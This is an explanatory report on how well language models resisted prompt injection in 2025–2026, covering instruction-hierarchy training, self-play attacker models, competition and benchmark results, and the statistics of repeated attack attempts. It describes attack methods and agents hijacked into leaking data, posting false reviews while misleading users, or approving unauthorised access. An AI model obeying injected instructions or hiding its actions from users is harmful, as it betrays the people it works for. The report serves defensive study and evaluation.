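The average failure rate fell from 15.9% to 5.9%, a reduction of nearly two thirds. Some of the 16 benchmarks use the same kinds of task as the training, so the average overstates performance on unfamiliar tasks. Scores also improved on several benchmarks that were quite different from the training tasks. The perfect score on the internal injection test comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2 was only three points.

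The training also made the model better at following safety policies. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model did not become less helpful. They think the training helped because a harmful user request is also a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one.

To test the model against adaptive attackers, the researchers hired 127 remote workers, who could revise their attacks and earned a bonus for succeeding. The workers eventually succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Adding a monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each answer for violations, lowered the share of tasks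 on which an attack succeeded to 7.1%.

The researchers kept the defended model fixed and used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack it. The attack success rate started low and rose as the attacker learned, though the monitor slowed the rise considerably. So the defended model's training had removed the weaknesses that were easiest to find, but an attacker with enough practice could still find others.

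### What the model gives up

The last two rows of the table show the clearest drawbacks of IH-Challenge. After training, the model's win rate against o1 in chats fell by five percentage points, and its score on a measure designed to reflect users' style preferences fell by 0.06. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, and they are modest next to the gain in robustness. But the chats used to measure them resemble what people ask ChatGPT in practice, and most of those people aren't under attack.

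The side effects would have been larger if the training had not included harmless requests that look forbidden. When the researchers left these out, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Training also changes how useful other protections are. Repeating the developer's instruction after the user's text, or having a second model rewrite the answer, made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust with a small loss of capability. On the trained model, the same measures added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some lowered both. The monitor was worth adding against attackers who adapted, but its benefit did not show up in tests with fixed attacks.

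### An attacker that learns at the same time

Guo and colleagues trained a defender against a fixed attacking model and an attacker against a fixed defender, and ended by asking what would happen if both trained together. OpenAI published results of doing so in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that learned by *self-play*, in which it and its opponents improved by training against one another.

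Other researchers had already tried parts of this. The GPT-Red researchers group Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) with earlier projects that either prompted an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) used self-play to make models safer against harmful requests. Its defenders scored better on safety benchmarks than defenders trained against a fixed attacker, by 65.5% on one of them. The paper also proves that the defender would respond safely to any attack if training reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can improve by changing only its own strategy. Training on real models may never reach that state, so the proof gives a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee the result.

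GPT-Red's training repeats a loop:

1. The training program chooses a task, such as answering a question from web pages, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses one place in the material that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email body or a single search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and submits a final version. The program discards the practice attempts.
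4. A mixture of ordinary code and language models checks that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Requiring the defender to finish the task serves the same purpose as the harmless requests in IH-Challenge, because a defender that stops whenever it sees something suspicious gets no credit for the unfinished task. The validity check prevents the attacker from earning rewards with changes that no real outsider could make.

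Wallace and colleagues found early on that an attacker trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained the attacker against a varied group of defenders, including some that resisted particular attacks very well, so that it had to look for each defender's weakness. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker was adjusting to its opponent. Training only the attacker, while the defenders stayed fixed, gave worse results against defenders it had not seen.

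A smaller controlled experiment on direct injection compared three ways of training the defender. One defender faced a fixed attacking model that received no feedback, another faced a fixed model that could test its draft attacks, and the third faced an attacker that learned by self-play. The third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks kept out of training. This is the best evidence that self-play helped, because little else differed between the three setups.

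To build the full version of GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it spends on the reinforcement learning of a main model. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, reports that this attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the competition scenarios of Dziemian and colleagues, compared with 13% for human attackers. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. OpenAI keeps the attacker separate from its public models and does not release it.

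OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on injections generated by GPT-Red. The researchers sorted a set of these attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one dataset from each area, such as web search, and one entire area, software work by agents. During training, GPT-5.6's resistance to the withheld attacks and tasks rose above 50%, reaching 89% on some. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks in a class of direct injections found by an early version of GPT-Red, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

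GPT-Red accounts for only part of the difference between those two models, because OpenAI trained them months apart and on different data. OpenAI had also begun using weaker versions of GPT-Red earlier, with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the company's summary, so the models in between had already benefited from it. From measurements of its own model, OpenAI reports no loss of general capability and says the model did not become robust by refusing legitimate requests. The researchers also say that GPT-Red has had less training with images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks.

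### More attacks, or more kinds of attack?

A study reported in November 2026 found that training a model on a larger collection of successful attacks often left it weaker than training it on a smaller one. Zorz (2026) describes the work, by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

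The researchers ran two published attack programs, *PISmith* (2026) and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. Both programs use reinforcement learning to improve their attacks. In a test on GPT-5 nano, an OpenAI model trained to resist injection, *PISmith* succeeded in up to 95% of cases, while every fixed attack failed. The researchers collected the attacks that worked from each program and used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

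| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest success rate of a new attack after training | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith had produced two thirds more successful attacks, and on twice as many tasks, but the model trained on its attacks was hijacked more often. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested.

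They attribute this to attack programs reusing any technique that succeeds. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include checks to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording, so a program can pass them by rewording the same attack. By the researchers' measure, both collections gained little that was new after an early point in the process. A model trained on such a collection sees thousands of examples of only a few techniques, and may learn little about resisting others. The GPT-Red team had the same problem when its attacker had only one opponent.

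The final test used only 40 tasks, so the two rates represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. If the models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, according to a rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent. The researchers had also chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks succeeded on them before any training, so neither rate estimates how often injection works in general. The two collections came from different programs and may have differed in more than their variety. A cleaner experiment would draw collections of equal size from one program and vary only the number of techniques. Still, three of the four setups agreed, which makes chance a less likely explanation and is enough evidence to treat the raw number of attacks as a poor guide to how well a model has been trained.

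To address the problem, the researchers built PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack program an extra reward for succeeding with a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On the AgentDojo benchmark, ready-made attacks against two small models trained this way succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attack programs that revised their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

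According to Zorz, standard training methods can teach an agent to give up on a task as soon as its data looks suspicious, but PIPETTE did not make its agents quicker to give up. With no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of its tasks before the training and 64.95% after. If the test used all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks, that is a difference of three tasks, which shows no loss of ability but is too small to show a real gain. PIPETTE changed both the attacks used in training and how the agent learned to respond to them, so these results can't show how much of the improvement in resisting attacks came from the variety of attacks alone.

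Tests need varied attacks as well. *AutoPI* (2026), which uses a classification of techniques to steer an attack program towards attacks that differ from one another, points out that robustness depends on the worst case. A test that omits one technique can overstate a model's robustness, however thoroughly it covers the others. If a laboratory trains and tests its model with the same narrow attack program, the measured attack success rate could therefore fall while the model remains open to attacks that the program never tried. OpenAI reduces this risk by withholding whole areas of work from training, and testing with human attackers, as Guo and colleagues did, also reduces it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of twelve published defences, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed how far a reported attack success rate can rise once attackers adapt to the defence.

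## How often does plain-text injection still work on the models of 2026?

The largest body of evidence comes from Gray Swan's public competition, whose results Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

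These rates are much lower than the early ones. In 2022, fixed, handwritten attacks hijacked the best version of GPT-3 in 58.6% of attempts. In the competition, people could see each reply and revise their attacks, yet they succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model. Part of the difference comes from the competition's stricter definition of success, which usually required an attack to stay hidden from the user as well.

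The models were current at the end of 2025. Besides Claude and Gemini, they included two of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, xAI's Grok 4, two of Amazon's Nova models and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Participants saw the models under random code names, so they didn't know whose model they were attacking. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters that run alongside a model, and ten of the 13 models answered without first writing out their reasoning. The rates therefore describe the models alone, and products built on them may resist attacks better. Gray Swan ran the competition and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the idea, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which all had models in the test, commented on the text.

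### Attacks that the user does not notice

Most people read an agent's final reply and not the long record of its actions, so an attack can do more damage if the reply gives no hint of it. In most scenarios, a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack needed more than 7 on each to succeed. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed the injection and the harmful action. Some scenarios also required the agent to mislead the user about what it had done. In one, a user asked for a five-star product review, and the attacker had to make the agent post a one-star review while telling the user it had posted five stars.

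This requirement lowered the rates of some models more than others. After a harmful action, about 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies passed the second judge, but only 24% of Opus 4.5's did. Dividing Opus 4.5's 0.5% success rate by 24% suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, compared with 16% for Gemini. Gemini was therefore about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 when judged by actions alone, compared with 17 times when the replies also had to pass the second judge. This calculation is rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two judges. For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data, the higher, action-only rates are more relevant.

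### What the attackers knew

The rules gave attackers information that someone attacking a stranger's assistant would first have to find out. Each attacker controlled one passage in one source, such as an email or a comment in a file. Attackers could read the whole conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could see which tools it had already used. The rules were stricter than real life in one respect, because the agent had only one turn to act and attackers could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

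Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real-world attacks succeed. The bound allows for what attackers might know but not for their skill. Skill and persistence varied widely even among the participants, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes.

Participants kept succeeding against every model at a roughly constant rate until the end. A single template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

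### Tools, screens and code

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.13% on agents that operated a computer through screenshots, and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents resisted best because their scenarios came from records of real coding sessions, which resemble safety training material. If that is right, the simulated tools in the other scenarios may have made agents look more vulnerable than they would be in practice.

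The order was different for some models. Screens were the weakest point of Opus 4.5, at 1.1% compared with 0.6% for tools. The gap was much larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16.2% compared with 8.9%. (The paper names Opus 4.5 as the only exception to the general order, but its own figures for Gemini make a second.)

### Capability and model family

The competition results don't support the conclusion of several early studies that more capable models are easier to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly less vulnerable, with a correlation of −0.31, but a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance in a sample of 13 models.

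Attack success rates varied more with the company that trained the model than with the model's capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi K2. The Claude and GPT families had notably lower rates than the rest. Within the Claude family, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The differences between companies fit the training experiments, in which the same model became much harder to hijack while its general ability barely changed.

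Meta's SecAlign-70B is a useful test of that evidence because its main purpose is to resist injection. Its attack success rate was unremarkable, and higher than those of the Claude and GPT models. The researchers later assembled a set of successful attacks, keeping at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. The set included 217 attacks on SecAlign-70B, so participants must have attacked it successfully in at least 25 scenarios. It could enter at most 33, because it can't read images. Its developers had described it as more robust than existing industry solutions, but it was not more robust than the best commercial models of late 2025. The competition did not include an ordinary version of the same Llama model, so the result can't show how much the training helped.

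Dziemian and colleagues also replayed all 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, so a developer who uses a less robust model is exposed even to attacks written for the strongest one. Attacks written for the other models pose little threat to Opus 4.5, and those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models in the replay, never worked on it. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, followed 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

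### A fixed benchmark drawn from the competitions

Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and builds a fixed benchmark from the attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests published on 1 September, gives results on a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had transferred well between models and ran the tests itself. The attackers' goals were harmful and hard to reverse, such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or making an unwanted payment.

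In Anthropic's comparison, a single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 1.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Two days later OpenAI released a model that narrowed the gap. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on almost the same benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. The table combines both companies' figures.

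| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Small differences in this table mean little. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks, and the models did not all run under the same conditions. The Claude models ran without any protection designed for injection, but with Anthropic's usual classifiers for dangerous content. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may add protections of their own. OpenAI says the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested had its safeguards enabled.

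Some of the results for Fable 5.1 come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's classifiers pass requests to it when they detect something related to hacking. This happened in 23% of all Fable 5.1 runs and about half of its coding runs. The substitution made no visible difference in this benchmark, since attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered.

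Those percentages come from very few successful attacks. Opus 4.8 was hijacked once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 four times in 5,471. The breakdown by channel depends on the same five successes. Within 15 attempts, the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.0% for tool use, 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for computer use through a graphical interface. Computer use looks like the weak point, as it was for Opus 4.5 in the competition, but one or two more successes in the other channels would noticeably change the breakdown.

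### Why the benchmark leaves out some models

Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Participants tailor their attacks to the model they are targeting, so a benchmark built from their successful attacks is harder for that model than for one they didn't target. This effect can be large. When the researchers replayed the competition's attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had originally succeeded, at least half worked again, but only 2.5% of the full set worked on Opus 4.5.

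Leaving out the targeted models makes the comparison fairer, but it also limits what the low rates can show. A new model faces only attacks that people wrote for other models, so its 1.0% or 8.5% measures how well it resists existing attacks. The rate may be higher once skilled attackers have studied the model. Developers may also have an advantage from their role in the competitions, because Gray Swan later gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones to help it train better defences. Gray Swan held back the rest to keep the benchmark fair.

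The success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in an earlier version of the benchmark, compared with 4.8% in September. By then, Anthropic had dropped the older models, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. It had also begun testing Opus 5 with the automatic switch to an older model, so the higher rate doesn't mean that Opus 5 itself had become weaker.

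### OpenAI's tests of its own models

OpenAI also tests its models against GPT-Red, an attacking model it trained by self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of that model. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the other two versions, Terra and Luna. This gap between direct and indirect attacks is plausible. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the developer, and the role labels mark whose instructions take priority. An agent reading a web page has to use the page's contents while ignoring any instructions in them.

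In September, OpenAI reported that indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop by a factor of about 18. Direct attacks on Astra succeeded 0.01% of the time. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% between the same two models, a factor of only about three. OpenAI averages over single queries while Gray Swan allows 15 attempts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red, and a model should improve most against the kind of attacker it was trained on. Gray Swan's attacks were written by people, so they are a better test of how far the improvement extends.

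OpenAI's reporting on injection has changed quickly. VentureBeat noted that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered injection in a single section, about known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. By September OpenAI had retired the connector test and another for search and function calls, because recent models scored too close to perfect for either to be informative. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI saying something similar about several of its tests for developer tools and browsing, on which its latest model as of July scored above 97%.

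GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on another test in the Astra card. OpenAI gave models a browsing task where they could find a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged them to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information or approving unauthorised access. OpenAI presents this as a test of unwanted communication between agents, but it also fits the definition of an indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board. The rate was 11% for GPT-6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna.

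OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. It is still almost 14 times the same model's 3.77% on OpenAI's main test of indirect injection. The main test contained attacks from a program that OpenAI had also used for training, whereas the board presented the instructions as messages from other agents. Evidently, a model that does well on the attacks its developer has prepared for can still do badly in a situation that few people would have considered an attack.

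### Documents from industry

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports a far higher rate than any of these, with injections succeeding in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). The researchers, at Purdue University, had five models turn industrial documents into structured records. The six tasks included summarising chemical hazards from a safety data sheet, comparing suppliers' offers and classifying goods for customs. The researchers placed an unwanted instruction either inside the document or at the end of the prompt.

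| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The average mostly reflects the choice of models. Four of the five, GPT-4o and three small open models, date from 2023 and 2024. Only Claude Sonnet represents the models of 2026, and its rate was about a sixth of the average. (The paper calls it Sonnet 4.6 in the list of models and Sonnet 5 in the results.) The 65.1% is therefore a poor estimate for a company using a leading model. It is more relevant to companies that run small open models on their own computers, perhaps to avoid sending confidential documents to an outside service.

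Claude's 10.7% is also far above its near-zero rates on Gray Swan's benchmark, and almost all of it comes from instructions to change a fact. Claude Sonnet followed these in 45% of Watson and colleagues' trials, and GPT-4o followed them in every trial. Claude Sonnet never followed instructions to override the task, and it followed instructions to leave information out, break the required format or leak confidential details in between 1% and 5% of trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a figure is hard to recognise as an attack because people make such requests all the time.

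The study may exaggerate this weakness in two ways. First, it included instructions placed at the end of the prompt, which succeeded 73.2% of the time across all models, compared with 57.0% for instructions inside the document. A model has no obvious way to tell an attacker's correction at the end of a prompt from the user's own, and following such a correction would often be right. So 57.0% is the better figure for indirect injection. Second, a program scored each output by searching for signs of the injected text, which Claude sometimes mentioned in a warning. In one procurement task, Claude reported an instruction to change a price to one cent, said it had ignored the instruction and gave the correct price. A simple search for the false price could count that answer as a successful attack.

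*SecFid*, another test of text tasks, from the University of Illinois, also found injection success rates well above those on the agent benchmarks. Across its 1,168 examples, Claude Opus 4.6 did not carry out the injected instruction 85.2% of the time, so the injection succeeded 14.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 36.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 45.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These models are older than the ones in the September system cards, and Flash-Lite is a lighter version.

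*SecFid* also measured whether models kept the content they were supposed to keep. For example, a model translating a document should translate any instructions in it, rather than obey them or leave them out. Opus 4.6 preserved such content 67.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 90.4%. None of the 48 configurations tested was best on both measures. The more resistant models therefore seem to get some of their security by discarding suspicious text, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

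Text tasks may be harder to defend than tasks in which an agent takes actions. If an agent asked to summarise mail sends a file to a stranger, that action has little to do with its task. But when a model fills in a form from a document, it writes text into the same fields whether it obeys the injection or does the task, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

### Six thousand failures on one assistant

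At the other extreme, members of the public made some 6,000 attempts to hijack one AI assistant in an open challenge, and all of them failed. About 30 would have succeeded at the 0.5% rate measured for Opus 4.5 in the competition. If the attempts were independent and equally good, zero successes would suggest a true rate below about 0.05%.

But attempts on the same target are not independent, because whatever stops one attack is likely to stop others like it. In the competition, participants made an average of more than 300 attempts on Opus 4.5 in each scenario, and in 24 of the 37 scenarios they never succeeded. An assistant with a single secret or task resembles one of those scenarios. The challenge is good evidence that a well-configured assistant can withstand attacks from many strangers, but it is little evidence of how the same model would do in a different job, with other tools and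 other things to protect.

### Three readings of the low rates

Commentators disagree about what these results mean. The Decoder suggested in the summer of 2026 that Claude Opus 5 may have solved injection for web browsers, after Anthropic reported no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. Newer models do resist these attacks better. In May, according to VentureBeat, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards, and in 50.7% on the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In Anthropic's September test, which used different scenarios, the rate without safeguards was 2.09% for Opus 5 and 2.64% for Fable 5.1.

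Those last two figures give only limited support to the optimistic reading. Without safeguards, at least one attack on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of the 110 scenarios, and the rate fell to zero only after Anthropic switched on its detectors and a check on the agent's actions. "Solved" could therefore describe Anthropic's product, but not the model alone. The attacks in the September test had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even without these reservations, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about one scenario in 50.

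The security expert Bruce Schneier is less optimistic. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he acknowledges the improvement but regards injection as impossible to prevent in general. This agrees with David C's argument that a model has no separate channel for instructions, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier and The Decoder do not contradict each other, because an attack can be very rare in one product and still be impossible to rule out.

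How much the remaining risk matters depends on how often an agent meets an attack. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious problem because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% is the share of attacks that succeed, and most inputs are harmless. If an agent read 2,000 messages a day and one in 10,000 contained an injection as good as those in the competition, it would meet an attack about every five days. It would be hijacked about once in three years at a success rate of 0.5%, and about once in two months at 8.5%. A company running 1,000 such agents at the lower rate would have about one hijacked every day. The message volume, attack frequency and number of agents in this example are invented. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common such attacks are, so a laboratory's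 success rate can't be converted into a probability of harm.

Willison objects instead that resisting today's attackers doesn't guarantee resisting a better one, and the evidence supports this objection most clearly. GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, beat GPT-5.1 in far more of the competition's scenarios than people had. *SecPO* (2026) reports that an attack program that revised its attempts succeeded within 800 tries on 11.3% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, both models of 2026.

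## Why do published success rates for the same model differ so much?

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 0.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's public competition and in 8.0% of attempts in Anthropic's own browser test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. These figures don't contradict one another, because the tests differed in how many attempts attackers had, how good the attacks were, what work the agent was doing and how success was counted.

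### Repeated attempts

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, *k* attempts would all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 4.7%, the formula comes fairly close to the published rate for Opus 4.5 at ten attempts but is far off at 100.

| Attempts allowed | Published rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
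|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula goes wrong because real attacks and scenarios differ in difficulty, so failures cluster in the same places.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding in 63 of every 100 scenarios, and the other 37 can't be broken at all. The success rate would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% within ten and 63.0% within 100. These rates almost exactly match the published figures. After 50 attempts, an attacker would have broken about 98% of the breakable scenarios, and nearly all further attempts would be wasted.

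If the average success rate stays the same, differences between scenarios can only lower the chance that an attacker succeeds within *k* attempts. The formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who keeps drawing from the same set of attacks, though one who learns from each failure can exceed it.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported 2,800 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 5 while it operated a computer, spread evenly over 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all clustered in one scenario. If the successes had been scattered at random, they would have occurred in about nine scenarios.

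*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains a similar pattern in earlier studies that let models try mathematics and programming problems many times, or made many attempts to jailbreak a model. In both cases, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of *k*, the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by about the same number. On any single problem, this quantity falls exponentially, which is much faster. It falls slowly for the average because some problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt, and a few of these remain unsolved however many attempts are made.

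The three figures for Opus 4.5 roughly fit this pattern. The negative logarithm of the success rate falls by a factor of 2.8 between one attempt and ten, and by 2.4 between ten and 100. (If attempts were independent, the second factor would be more than 100.) Another fall by 2.4 would put the success rate at about 82% for 1,000 attempts, whereas in the invented example it would stay at 63%. Three points are too few to tell which is closer to the truth, so the curve doesn't show whether the unbroken scenarios were safe or would have been broken with more attempts.

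### An attacker trained for the test

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most resistant model in Anthropic's comparison on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, where single attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. But in a coding test in the same system card, attacks on the model succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios.

The attacker in the coding test was Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human guidance. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged against the newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September Anthropic also published results for a stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

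The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in September. The models ran without Anthropic's injection detectors and wrote out their reasoning before acting, which the company calls *thinking*.

| Model | Coding, older Shade | Coding, stronger Shade | Computer use, Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% |
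| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% |

The two coding columns isolate the effect of the attacker, because the models and scenarios are the same in both. The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the older attacker to 90.93% with the stronger one, which broke all 40 scenarios. Opus 5 resisted the older attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but was more vulnerable to the stronger one.

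Most of the coding results reported for Fable 5.1 come from Opus 4.8, because requests related to hacking are automatically switched to that model. In the older Shade test, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses counted as Fable 5.1's. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, they succeeded on roughly 90% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered.

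These results suggest that Fable 5.1 is far more resistant than the 9.26% figure implies, but they don't prove it. The classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most effective attacks. The 9.26% figure still matters to customers because the same automatic switch operates in Anthropic's products.

Anthropic describes the Shade tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the test scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The rates therefore probably overstate the risk to an ordinary company from a stranger who sends one email. They better indicate the risk from an attacker who can get a copy of the agent and practise in private.

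The tests could also miss some risks. Shade learned what works on earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan did not retrain it on the new ones, so it has not learned to exploit any weakness that only the new models have.

The gap in attack success rates between the two versions of Shade is comparable to the one Nasr and colleagues found when they used adaptive attacks to test defences with reported rates near zero.

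### The same test in July and September

In July 2026, the older Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of coding attempts and in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported successful attacks on the same model in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 scenarios. Both tests used 200 attempts per scenario with thinking on.

Anthropic describes two changes to the test. The September results were the first to include the automatic switch to an older model, and 57% of the valid responses in the Opus 5 test came from Opus 4.8. Gray Swan had also found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had mistakenly left thinking optional for the Claude 5 models, because Anthropic's service had begun to switch it on by default.

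The labelling error can't explain the rise from 0.56% to 2.68%, since thinking was on in both cases. It may explain part of the rise in the rate without thinking, from 0.41% to 3.61%.

The switch to Opus 4.8 better explains the increase. If Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests with its July success rate of 7.03%, and Opus 5 answered the rest with a rate of 0.56%, the combined rate would be about 4.2%, which is more than enough to account for the increase. Claude Sonnet 5 is a useful comparison because Opus 4.8 never answered for it. Its rate with thinking barely changed, from 0.31% in July to 0.3% in September, with successes in seven scenarios both times.

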